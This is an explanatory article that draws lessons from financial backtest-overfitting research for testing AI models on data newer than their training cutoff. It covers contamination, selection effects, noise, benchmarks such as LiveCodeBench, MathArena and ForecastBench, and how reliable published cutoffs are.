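# What backtest overfitting research teaches about testing AI on data from after the training cutoff

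## What do a financial backtest and a post-cutoff AI test have in common?

Backtest overfitting happens when an investment researcher tries many trading strategies on the same past prices and keeps the one with the best record. That strategy may have done well only by chance, in which case it earns nothing afterwards. Investors have long guarded against this by testing a strategy on a later period that its designer did not use.

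AI developers and benchmark makers often use a similar safeguard for a different reason. They test models on questions newer than the training data. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text that its developer gathers from much of the public internet. If a test question has been online for years, the model may have seen the answer in training, so a correct reply proves little.

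### How a backtest works

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have done on past data whose outcomes are already known. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) illustrate it with a popular rule called crossing moving averages. Each day, an investor compares a stock's average price over the last *m* days with its average over the last *n* days, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The investor owns the stock whenever the short average is above the long one, and otherwise stays out. To backtest the rule with *m* = 20 and *n* = 100, a researcher goes through, say, ten years of daily prices, records when the investor would have bought and sold, and adds up the gains and losses.

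The idea doesn't specify *m* and *n*, so the researcher can test every pair and keep the most profitable. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) count at least five adjustable numbers even in the simplest version: the two lengths, the buying and selling thresholds, and a loss limit that forces a sale. Across thousands of securities, there are billions of combinations. A configuration is one full set of choices, and a trial is one configuration scored on the data, whether or not anybody reports the result.

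The usual score for a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Analysts annualize it by multiplying it by the square root of the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.25 × √12, or about 0.87. This is a rough estimate from a finite record. For strategies with no skill, yearly ratios calculated from a single year of data scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so roughly one in six of these strategies will have a ratio above 1.

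In-sample data are the data a researcher uses to choose a strategy, and out-of-sample data play no part in that choice. With ten years of prices, a researcher might design the strategy on the first seven and hold back the last three. If the Sharpe ratio stays high in those three years, an investor has some reason to trust the strategy. Bailey and colleagues call this hold-out method perhaps the most common defence against overfitting among practitioners, but they argue that it fails because it does not account for how many configurations the researcher tried.

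### Training cutoffs and dated benchmarks

A language model's training cutoff is the date when its training data end, according to its developer. It matters because of contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts both exact copies of a test question and copies with superficial changes of wording as contamination. Outsiders can seldom search for either, since many developers keep their training data private. They can instead compare dates, because a question first published after the cutoff cannot be in the training data if the cutoff is right.

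Several benchmarks (sets of test items with a rule for scoring them) rest on this reasoning. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, and tags each problem with its contest date. The model writes a program for each problem, which counts as correct only if it passes all the problem's tests, about 17 per problem. LiveCodeBench scores each model only on problems from after its cutoff, or from after its release if the developer publishes no cutoff, so a later cutoff leaves fewer problems to test on. In May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, of which 349 dated from September 2023 or later.

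In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test AI models on problems from new mathematics contests. After each contest, they copy out the problems, check them for errors, and test the models within hours or at most a few days. Each model answers every problem four times, with its provider's recommended settings and no further tuning, and its score is the average. The public leaderboard has a warning sign next to any model released after the contest, because its developer could have trained on the problems. The precaution seems justified. The 2024 problems from AIME, an American qualifying exam, had long been online, and many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on them than their results on the new 2025 problems would predict, even after an adjustment for how human contestants did in the two years.

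Limiting a test to new questions makes it smaller. AIME has 30 problems, and the first seven contests in MathArena had a total of 162. MathArena has since become a permanent platform, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) adds newer contests and questions extracted from recent research papers.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes further by testing models on questions that nobody can answer yet. A program refills its question bank every night. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Dataset questions, such as whether a country will see more protests next month than this month, come from templates that the program fills with public statistics. Every two weeks the organisers draw a set of questions, and each model assigns a probability to each event. Teams that enter their own systems get the questions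 24 hours before the deadline.

Once the outcome of an event is known, the organisers compute the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that a ForecastBench round now has 250 questions of each kind, and that a new model waits 50 days for a place on the leaderboard because its score is unreliable before then. ForecastBench is a prospective test, meaning that the model and its answers are fixed before the outcomes exist. In LiveCodeBench and MathArena, the answers already exist at the time of the test, and the safeguard is that the model should not have seen them.

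### Testing after the cutoff and testing "as of" a date

AI researchers borrowed the word "backtesting" from finance; *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) cites Bailey and colleagues for it. AI researchers use the word for two kinds of test. In a post-cutoff test, the model gets items dated after its training cutoff. In an as-of test, the experimenter picks a past date, tells the model to use only what people knew by then, and asks what happened next. Unlike in a post-cutoff test, those events may have happened well before the cutoff and be covered in the training data.

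Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, make the distinction exact with two dates, the as-of date *t*₀ and the training cutoff *T*. Answers can leak if a question resolves between *t*₀ and *T*, but not if it resolves after *T*. Suppose a model has a cutoff of June 2024 and an experimenter sets the as-of date to January 2023. The model may answer from memory whether some country entered a recession by the end of 2023, but it has to predict who wins the American election of November 2024.

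As-of tests are popular because they can draw on many past events without waiting for new ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that scoring a model on real future events can take months or years. The newest models also have the fewest events after their cutoffs. However, telling a model to forget something does not remove it from the model.

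Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%, a threshold that splits the historical quarters about evenly. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for later quarters up to its actual training cutoff of October 2023, and 40% for quarters after that cutoff. The 40% figure comes from fewer than ten quarters and could easily have been 60% by chance. The 98.0% figure is more informative because it suggests that GPT-4o still drew on memorized data from the years it was told to ignore.

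Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a broader experiment, reported in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models about 200 forecasting questions that had resolved before all of their cutoffs and about 275 that had resolved after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the older and newer questions. Newer questions might be harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which fell inside one model's training period and outside the other's. The model that could have seen the outcomes scored 0.136 and the other 0.204 (lower is better), although the two did about equally well on later questions that neither could have seen. This comparison is only suggestive because it used one pair of models, and the model with the later cutoff also had fresher background knowledge,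 which could have helped it.

Results like these weaken the case for as-of tests much more than the case for post-cutoff tests. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of language models as portfolio managers, gave models only a date and asked for the returns of various asset classes. Every model's answers tracked the real returns for dates before its cutoff, but hardly any model's did for dates after it. The cutoff therefore appears to be a real boundary, although Paleka and colleagues warn that the published date is "more of a guideline than a guarantee".

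### How the parts correspond

A post-cutoff test has the same layout as a strategy with a held-back period.

| Financial backtest | Post-cutoff AI test |
|---|---|
| Strategy settings: averaging lengths, thresholds, loss limit | Model checkpoint (a version saved during training), prompt, tools, sampling settings |
| Earlier period, for designing the strategy | Training data, and any items the developer consults when choosing a configuration |
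| Later period, held back | Window after the training cutoff |
| Number of strategies tried | Number of checkpoints, prompts and submissions tried |
| Sharpe ratio | Share of items correct, or Brier score |
| Years of returns | Number of items and runs |

Bailey and colleagues observe that published financial backtests almost never report how many strategies were tried. AI leaderboards are somewhat more open, because anyone can count the entries. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026. But this count leaves out the prompts and checkpoints that teams discarded before settling on an entry.

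Financial backtests and post-cutoff AI tests differ most in the strength of the signal. Profitable patterns in markets are faint, and they get fainter as traders discover and exploit them. A model's skill at mathematics doesn't fade when other models acquire it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best average score across MathArena's tests rose from 45% to 84% in a year, a change far too large for luck. On the 2026 American mathematical olympiad, scores ranged from 98% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 down to 47% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and slightly less for another model, but six problems are too few to rank models reliably. Better evidence that the differences last comes from Balunovic and colleagues, who found rank correlations above 80% among three of their competitions, meaning that models finished in much the same order in each. A benchmark maker can also run a model again or add new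 problems, while a backtester has only one market history to work with.

The gaps between the leading models, however, are as small as those finance researchers are used to seeing. The top three models in the 2025 MathArena results scored 91.3%, 90.6% and 90.4%, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The lessons of backtesting therefore apply most to claims about which of several strong models is best, and much less to the claim that this year's models beat last year's.

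### Leakage, selection and noise

Leakage, selection effects and noise can make a score misleading in either field. Leakage occurs when information about the answers reaches the model by a route the test is meant to exclude. A selection effect is the upward bias from picking the best of several trials. Bailey and colleagues calculate that, on one year of data, the best of ten strategies with no skill has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. Noise is the chance variation in any score based on a limited number of items and runs.

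A safeguard against one of them can leave the others as they were. Take a contest of 30 brand-new problems and ten configurations of a model, each of which solves 70% of such problems in the long run, and treat every answer as an independent draw. Leakage is impossible here. Yet one run has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 8.4 percentage points, so any score from 54% to 86% would be unremarkable. If the developer runs all ten configurations and announces the best, the expected announcement is about 82%. (Real configurations of one model tend to fail on the same problems, which would make the bonus smaller.)

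If the developer instead commits to a single configuration in advance, the selection effect disappears and the expected score returns to 70%, with the same 8.4-point error as before. But if six of the 30 problems had circulated online before the cutoff and the model had memorised their answers, the expected score would rise to 76%.

A bigger test does not remove the error caused by leaked problems. With 3,000 problems, a fifth of them leaked, the standard error falls below one point, but the score stays close to 76%, which is still wrong. A bigger test does reduce the selection effect, because luck varies less between trials. The best of ten equally good, uncontaminated configurations would gain only about 1.3 points. But if the ten differ in how many answers they have memorised, the highest scorer tends to be the most contaminated, however many problems the test contains.

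## Why did finance stop trusting a later test period on its own?

Many investors still rely on a later test period. But since the early 2010s, researchers have argued that a good result in that period means little unless the investor knows how many strategies the developer tried. The results of strategies later used to trade real money provide considerable support for this argument.

### Five objections to the hold-out method

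In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey and colleagues give five objections to hold-out testing. The first is that market data are public, so the researcher has quite likely already used the held-back years. For example, someone who sets aside 2018 to 2020 today may have borrowed rules that other people developed on data from those years.

Memory causes a similar problem. An experienced researcher knows roughly how markets behaved in the test period, and that knowledge can shape the strategy, even unintentionally. Someone who remembers the crash of March 2020 may add a rule that sells when prices start to swing violently, and the rule will do well in a test period that includes March 2020. The surest remedy is to finalize the strategy and then wait for new data, as Leinweber and Sisk did when they presented a strategy at a conference and promised to report its results six months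 later.

The third objection is that most financial samples are too small to split. Bailey and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that hold-out needs at least 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. A short test period leaves a large error in the measured Sharpe ratio. For a strategy with little or no skill, the standard error of the yearly ratio is about 1/√*y*, where *y* is the number of years. With three years held back, that is 0.58. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 then has a 19% chance of losing money in the test period, and a strategy with no skill has a 19% chance of scoring above 0.5.

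A longer test period would reduce this error, but the fourth objection is that it leaves less data for designing the strategy. If researchers hold back the most recent years, they design the strategy without the data that most resemble the future. They could hold back the earliest years instead, but then the test would provide little evidence about present markets.

Finally, the hold-out method ignores the number of trials, which matters when more than one strategy is tested on the held-out data. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 strategies on seven years of data, picks the best, and scores it once on three further years that nobody has looked at. That score has no upward bias, because the three years played no part in the choice. But if the strategy fails, the researcher may go back and test another on the same three years. If a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing the hold-out test,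 the chance that at least one of 20 such strategies passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) points out that the hold-out method assumes only one test has taken place. The same problem arises if 20 firms test one strategy each and only the successful firm advertises. An investor who sees a single passing result cannot tell whether it was the first attempt or the twentieth.

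### How well the best of many worthless strategies scores

A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose a researcher tests *N* strategies that have no skill on one year of data. Their estimated Sharpe ratios behave like *N* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Z(*x*) be the probability that a draw falls below *x*, and let Z⁻¹ be the inverse of Z.

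On average, *N*(1 − Z(*x*)) of the strategies score above *x*. This average is one at the level α = Z⁻¹[1 − 1/*N*] and 1/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718) at the slightly higher level Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(*Ne*)]. The distance between these two levels is β. When *N* is large, raising the level by another β divides the average by about *e* each time, so about *e*⁻ᵘ strategies score above α + *u*β on average.

The best strategy scores below that level only if no strategy exceeds it. For rare, independent events with an average count of *e*⁻ᵘ, the probability of none is exp(−*e*⁻ᵘ). Statisticians call this the Gumbel distribution, and its mean is γ ≈ 0.577, the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expected best score is therefore about α + γβ, or written out in full:

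E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/*N*] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(*Ne*)]

For *N* = 10, the two inverse values are Z⁻¹[0.9] = 1.28 and Z⁻¹[0.963] = 1.79. The expected best Sharpe ratio is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57, from ten strategies that will earn nothing. (The formula is an approximation for large *N*. The exact figure for ten draws is 1.54.)

The expected best score rises quickly over the first few trials and slowly after that. This is bad for investors because a researcher can produce an impressive backtest with little computing power. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues point out that a strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 configurations, enough for an expected best Sharpe ratio above 2.6.

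More data reduce the problem. With *y* years, luck varies by only 1/√*y*, so the expected best ratio is the figure above divided by √*y*. Turning this round gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the best of *N* worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of some chosen value, such as 1:

minimum length ≈ (E[max] / chosen ratio)²

| Independent trials | Expected best ratio on one year of data | Years that bring it down to 1 |
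|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

A researcher with two years of data can therefore try about 7 configurations, and one with five years about 45, before the best one is expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. A backtest of exactly the minimum length still gives worthless strategies a good chance of scoring above 1, and Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient.

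The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which real trials seldom are. An experiment by Bailey and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They generated 1,000 days of prices, about four years, from a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of earlier ones, so no rule can predict it. They then searched for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss that would force a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The winning rule bought on the eleventh business day of each month, held for four days, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test put the probability that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%, because the test assumes that only one rule was tried.

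If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is roughly what it would predict for 100 independent trials. The difference is probably because many of the rules are nearly the same. For example, a rule that holds for four days makes almost the same trades as one that holds for five. The figure of 100 is rough because it comes from a single search, but it suggests that the raw number of configurations can greatly overstate how much luck could raise the best ratio.

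In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues added a real pattern to the data by raising the average return on the first five days of each month. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much above the 1.27 on random data, so a good backtest and a worthless one can have similar headline scores. The researchers then split the data in half in many different ways, each time picking the best rule on one half and checking it on the other. That rule fell below the median on the other half in 55% of cases for the random data and 13% for the data with a real pattern. The researchers call this share the probability of backtest overfitting.

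### Can the best backtest do worse than average?

In the calculation so far, the winner goes back to earning nothing. Bailey and colleagues argue that in markets it can go on to lose money. They simulated the records of many strategies without skill, split each record in half, and chose the strategy with the best first half. The winners had first-half Sharpe ratios between 1.2 and 2.6, and second-half ratios between about −1.5 and 1.5, centred on zero. They then repeated the simulation after adjusting every record to have the same average return over the whole period. This time the winners lost money in the second half, and those with the best first halves lost the most.

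The reason is arithmetic. Suppose two strategies both average 5% a year over ten years. If one earned 9% a year in the first five years, it must have earned 1% a year in the last five. If the other earned 4% at first, it must have earned 6% later. An investor who picks the strategy with the better results in the first five years therefore gets the lower return in the last five. Bailey and colleagues call this a compensation effect.

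Nothing forces real strategies to end up with the same average, so this version mainly illustrates the mechanism. A second version is closer to how markets might behave. Here a strategy's accumulated profit tends to drift back towards a long-run level after it has strayed:

*m*ₜ = (1 − φ)μ + φ*m*ₜ₋₁ + σεₜ

where *m* is the accumulated profit, μ the long-run level, φ a number between 0 and 1, and σε a random shock. The drift closes half of any gap after −ln 2 / ln φ observations, which is about 138 for φ = 0.995. A strategy with an excellent recent record is probably above its long-run level, so anyone who picks it for that record buys near the peak. Crowded trades, business cycles and burst bubbles could all have this effect.

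Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, compared the Sharpe ratios of about 60 published strategies before and after publication. The strategies with higher ratios before publication also tended to have higher ratios afterwards, at about 57% of the earlier level. Bailey and colleagues' conclusion that, without controls for overfitting, a good backtest is a sign of bad results to come therefore goes too far as a general rule. If compensation effects dominated, strategies with higher ratios before publication would tend to have lower ratios afterwards. These effects may still matter for particular strategies at particular times.

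Such an effect has no obvious cause in a test of AI models. A model that was lucky in April's mathematics contest is no more likely than its rivals to be unlucky in May's, because its April score does not influence which problems the organisers set. Its expected score falls back to its true level, but no lower. Forecasting tests are a possible exception. If a model leans towards predicting increases, and the quantities it forecasts tend to fall back after a rise, it will score well during the rise and badly straight afterwards, much like a strategy bought at its peak. Spreading the questions over many topics and months should reduce this problem.

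### What happened when strategies went live

Simulations on random data show that overfitting can happen. The best way to measure how much it costs investors is to study strategies that have both a backtest and a later record of live trading.

Investment banks sell "alternative beta" products, which follow fixed rules such as buying cheap assets or recent winners. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied these in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). They selected 215 distinct strategies with enough data from a database of about 3,000, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). On average, the backtests covered 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. According to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading. The median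 strategy lost 73% of its backtested ratio. More complex strategies tended to lose more, as one would expect if complexity gives designers more settings to adjust.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, found a similar figure in a newer and larger sample of 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. Liu rescaled every strategy to a volatility of 10% a year to make their returns comparable. The average strategy returned 4.1% a year in its backtest over the twelve months before launch, but 1.0% in the twelve months after, a fall of about three quarters. These returns leave out trading costs, so investors presumably did worse.

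It would be a mistake to put the whole of this fall down to overfitting. Liu compared each strategy with the average of all others of the same type, such as momentum strategies, which buy recent winners. Once live results were measured against these peers, a strategy's backtest had almost no power to predict them. The backtests had mostly recorded a good spell for that type of strategy, which any competitor would have enjoyed as well. Strategies launched after an unusually strong year for their type deteriorated most, and the gap in deterioration between the hottest and coldest fifths of launches was more than four percentage points. In other words, a designer could settle on one configuration without trying any others and still have a misleading backtest, if the bank launches it because that kind of strategy has just done well. (Liu works for an asset manager, Resonanz Capital, which supplied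 the data.)

Liu's sample also leaves out every strategy that an institution proposed but never launched. Liu treats the measured fall as a minimum because the gap between backtest and live trading would probably be wider across all proposed strategies.

### How much of the decline comes from traders?

A strategy can also stop working because other people start to use it. If a study correctly reports that a certain kind of share is too cheap, investors buy those shares, the price rises, and the profit shrinks. Someone who only compares the backtest with live trading cannot tell this apart from overfitting.

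McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found a rough way to separate the two. They collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. A predictor is a feature of a company, such as its size or recent share price, that is supposed to indicate which stocks will do better. For most predictors, they simulated a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and bets against the fifth with the worst. They measured its returns in three periods: the years the original study used, the time between then and publication, and the years after publication.

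The design is useful because of the gap between the end of a study's sample and its publication, which averages 56 months. The original researchers' selection cannot inflate returns in this gap, because those returns did not exist when they chose the predictor. Most investors also have not yet read the study. The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original samples. McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower than that in the gap and 58% lower after publication.

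They treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection, since some traders will have seen a working paper before the journal published it. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for trading on the published finding. Two other results also suggest that investors traded on the research. Trading volume in the relevant stocks rose after publication, and returns fell further for predictors based on stocks that are cheap to trade, where investors can exploit a finding most easily.

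The split is approximate. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, note that the 26% figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points because the gaps are short. On its own, that figure is compatible with a selection effect anywhere from zero to 46%.

Falck and colleagues looked for features of a strategy that predict how much of its Sharpe ratio disappears after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation, with newer strategies losing more. Either overfitting or copying by traders could explain this, since later researchers may have had to search harder for a result and later traders may have reacted faster. Three signs of overfitting explained another 15%: a more complicated formula and two measures of how far the result depended on a small number of stocks. Signs that a strategy was easy for traders to copy explained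 almost no additional variation.

This is some evidence that overfitting matters more than McLean and Pontiff suggest, but it isn't conclusive. Falck and colleagues explain why some strategies' performance declines more than others', not why performance declines on average. If trading reduced every strategy's performance by a third, measures of how easy a strategy is to copy would explain none of the differences, even though trading caused much of the decline. The study also tested eleven possible explanations on about 60 strategies, so its best predictors may look good partly by luck.

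### Most published predictors replicate

The formula for the best of *N* worthless strategies raises the possibility that the whole literature on stock returns is an illusion. Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed a stricter significance threshold to account for all the tests that others had run. They wrote that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false, but researchers on two later projects disagree.

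Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, tested 153 predictors in 93 countries and reported that 82.4% replicate. An earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang had put the figure at 35%. Most of the difference comes from decisions about what to count. A longer sample, a somewhat different list of predictors and small changes in how the portfolios were built raised the rate to 55.6%. Leaving out predictors that the original studies had never found significant raised it to 61.3%. The largest step, to 82.4%, came from judging each predictor by its alpha, the return left after subtracting what an investor would earn for bearing the same overall market risk. A standard correction for multiple testing then lowered the rate to 75.6%. Jensen and colleagues prefer their own statistical model, which pools information across similar predictors and brings the rate back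 to 82.4%.

A reader could reasonably object to some of these choices, and Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar methods. But even 55.6%, the rate before the more debatable steps, is far higher than chance would give. Selection also can't easily explain the results from other countries, because most of the original researchers had looked only at American stocks.

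Chen and Zimmermann asked the narrower question of whether another team could get the same results with the same methods. For 207 predictors from 140 papers, the answer was nearly always yes. They also explained why luck cannot account for the results. They used the *t*-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error, which is roughly the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A worthless predictor's *t*-statistic behaves like a standard normal draw, so the formula for the best of *N* applies to it directly. Of the 207 predictors, 74 had a *t*-statistic above 4. A worthless predictor reaches that level about once in 16,000 attempts, so producing all 74 by luck would have taken more than a million attempts.

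The random-walk search had no real patterns to find, so it is a poor model of this literature. When Yan and Zheng tried 18,113 strategies built mechanically from company accounts, about 30% had *t*-statistics beyond 2 in either direction, where luck alone would give about 5%. Chen and Zimmermann report that returns are about 30% weaker in portfolios that allow for the difficulty of trading small stocks. Many of these patterns may therefore be hard to profit from, but that doesn't mean they are due to luck.

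Chen and Zimmermann found that attempts to predict the return of the whole stock market replicate poorly, and worse than attempts to predict which stocks will beat others, though they based this on only two large studies.

### How much should a winning score shrink?

The random-walk search and the high replication rates are easier to reconcile with a small model, which Chen and Zimmermann use to estimate how much selection inflates published results. Write a predictor's *t*-statistic as *t* = θ + *Z*, where θ is its true average return in units of the standard error and *Z* is luck. Suppose that θ varies from one predictor to the next, with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. If both θ and *Z* follow normal distributions, the best estimate of θ is

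θ ≈ (1 − 1/(1 + *s*²)) × *t*

If *s* = 0, as in the random-walk search, no predictor has any value and the right estimate is zero however high *t* is. If *s* = 1, true differences are as large as those due to luck, and any score should be cut in half. Chen and Zimmermann find that *s* has to be about 3 to produce as many high *t*-statistics as the literature contains, which makes the correction 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Three separate research teams estimate the correction at between 10% and 15% of the original returns.

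So selection probably explains a fairly small part of the 58% decline in published predictors' returns, and trading or other changes in the market explain more. I would not apply that conclusion to bank products, because outsiders cannot see the discarded strategies. The average product lost about three quarters of its return soon after launch, and Liu's results suggest that good market conditions before launch account for much of that loss.

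AI testing has no real counterpart to trading on a finding, because a high score doesn't lead anyone to act in ways that lower the next one. If anything, publishing a benchmark raises later scores, because developers can then train on its questions. The declines of 58% and 73% are therefore poor guides to how much an AI result will shrink on new items.

The formula for θ is a better guide, with the group's average score in place of zero. Suppose a developer compares many configurations of one model, their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. Then *s* is 1/3 and the correction is 90%, so a configuration that scores 5 points above the average is probably only half a point better than average. Now suppose the developer compares models of very different ability, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15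 points. With the same standard error, *s* is 5 and the correction is about 4%, so a model that scores 20 points above the average is probably about 19 points better than average.

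## Does a date after the training cutoff guarantee that the model has not seen the answer?

A date after the cutoff makes it much less likely that a model has memorised an answer, but it isn't a guarantee. The published cutoff may be wrong, the item may be older than it looks, and a model with search tools may find the answer during the test. Questions about past events pose further problems because the experimenter has to recreate what people knew at the time.

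### How exact is a training cutoff?

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, as Paleka and colleagues point out. A date can be accurate enough for that purpose but not for a test. It may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from general text. Later stages use other data, such as people's ratings of the model's answers, and some of that data may be newer than the published date.

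Paleka and colleagues looked for a model that could answer questions about events after its documented training cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a documented cutoff of October 2023, and when they asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This doesn't prove leakage, because in early October newspapers were already reporting plans for a meeting, and the model could have guessed the day.

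The software around a model can also supply newer facts. Chat products usually put a hidden set of instructions, the system prompt, before the user's message. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, which took place two months after the model's training cutoff.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured when models' knowledge actually ends. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or a company's share price at the end of a month. For most of these facts, the model had to pick the right value out of four. They excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340 facts and a chance score of about 27%. They put the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which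 its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its level for 2015 to 2020.

For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches the official cutoff of September 2024. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B dropped to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its official cutoff. So the published dates were mostly accurate or later than the measured ones. But this method would miss a small leak. A model that had learned one in twenty of the next quarter's facts would score about 31%, far below the midpoint.

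A model that runs on its developer's servers can also change after its release. Qian and colleagues excluded one model because they couldn't verify which version the service was running. Paleka and colleagues say that most providers keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fixed under each version name. If the weights are fixed, the release date is a safer boundary than the cutoff, because the weights can't contain anything from after the release. Testers who don't want to wait for the release date can leave a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the start of their test data.

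### Is the item as new as its date?

The date on a contest problem is the day of the contest, but the people who wrote and reviewed it saw it earlier. If one of them posted a draft online or sold it to an AI developer, a model could train on it before then. Outsiders can seldom rule this out, although few people see a major contest's problems in advance.

A more common problem is that new test questions can draw on older material. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private medical test based on published case reports. The questions are new and secret, but the reports have been online for years, so a model may answer from memory. Forecasting questions can also predate the cutoff. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model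 trained in 2024 could have read their estimates and repeated them. It could not have seen the outcome, but a claim that it "matches human forecasters" would be circular.

Backtests in finance have the opposite problem with dates. A company publishes its results for the year to December 31 some weeks later. If a database files them under December 31, a backtest can trade in early January on figures that no investor had yet. In both fields, the date that matters is when the information first became available, which can be earlier or later than the recorded date.

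### Why do clean test windows expire?

A fixed set of questions stays uncontaminated only for models whose training data end before the questions were published. The newest problems in LiveCodeBench v6 are from April 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for a model released on September 1, 2026, lists June 2026 as the end of the model's training data, so LiveCodeBench v6 contains no post-cutoff problems for that model.

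New models also have little material from after their cutoffs to be tested on at release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release on June 9, which leaves four full months of events between them. Fable 5.1 had only two, July and August. Paleka and colleagues described this trend in 2025 and warned that short windows leave fewer questions and allow only short-range forecasts. The window for any one model grows over time, but a comparison of several models can use only items newer than the latest cutoff among them.

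Live benchmarks solve this problem to different degrees. ForecastBench always has fresh questions for the newest models. In mathematics, the supply of new problems depends on the contest calendar. The AIME is in February and the American olympiad is in March, so the 2026 editions of both fall before a June 2026 cutoff. The International Mathematical Olympiad is in July, but it has only six problems. MathArena's questions from new research papers can help between contests, because papers appear all year. Programming websites also hold contests all year, but somebody has to keep collecting the problems.

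Researchers still test models on problems published before the models were released. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for small models on benchmarks including LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME. They used versions of Qwen3, which came out about two months after that AIME, so the dates cannot rule out contamination. Possible contamination matters little for their comparison of training methods, because every method started from the same models, but it matters more for their claim that a model with under a billion parameters had reached 26% on the AIME for the first time.

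An AI test window can become invalid before anyone has used it if the next model's training data include it. In finance, by contrast, a held-back period becomes less reliable through repeated use.

### Looking up the answer during the test

A model that can search the web may find the test and its answers, even if the test was written after the training cutoff. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination because it depends on what happened in a particular run. The same model may look up an answer in one run and work it out in the next, so a benchmark's makers can't certify that it is free of this problem. Whoever runs the test has to restrict the model's access, read the record of what it did, and report both with the score.

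The answer may also be inside the test environment. Programming tasks often use real bugs from public software, and the software's change history can include the later fix, which the model could read even without internet access.

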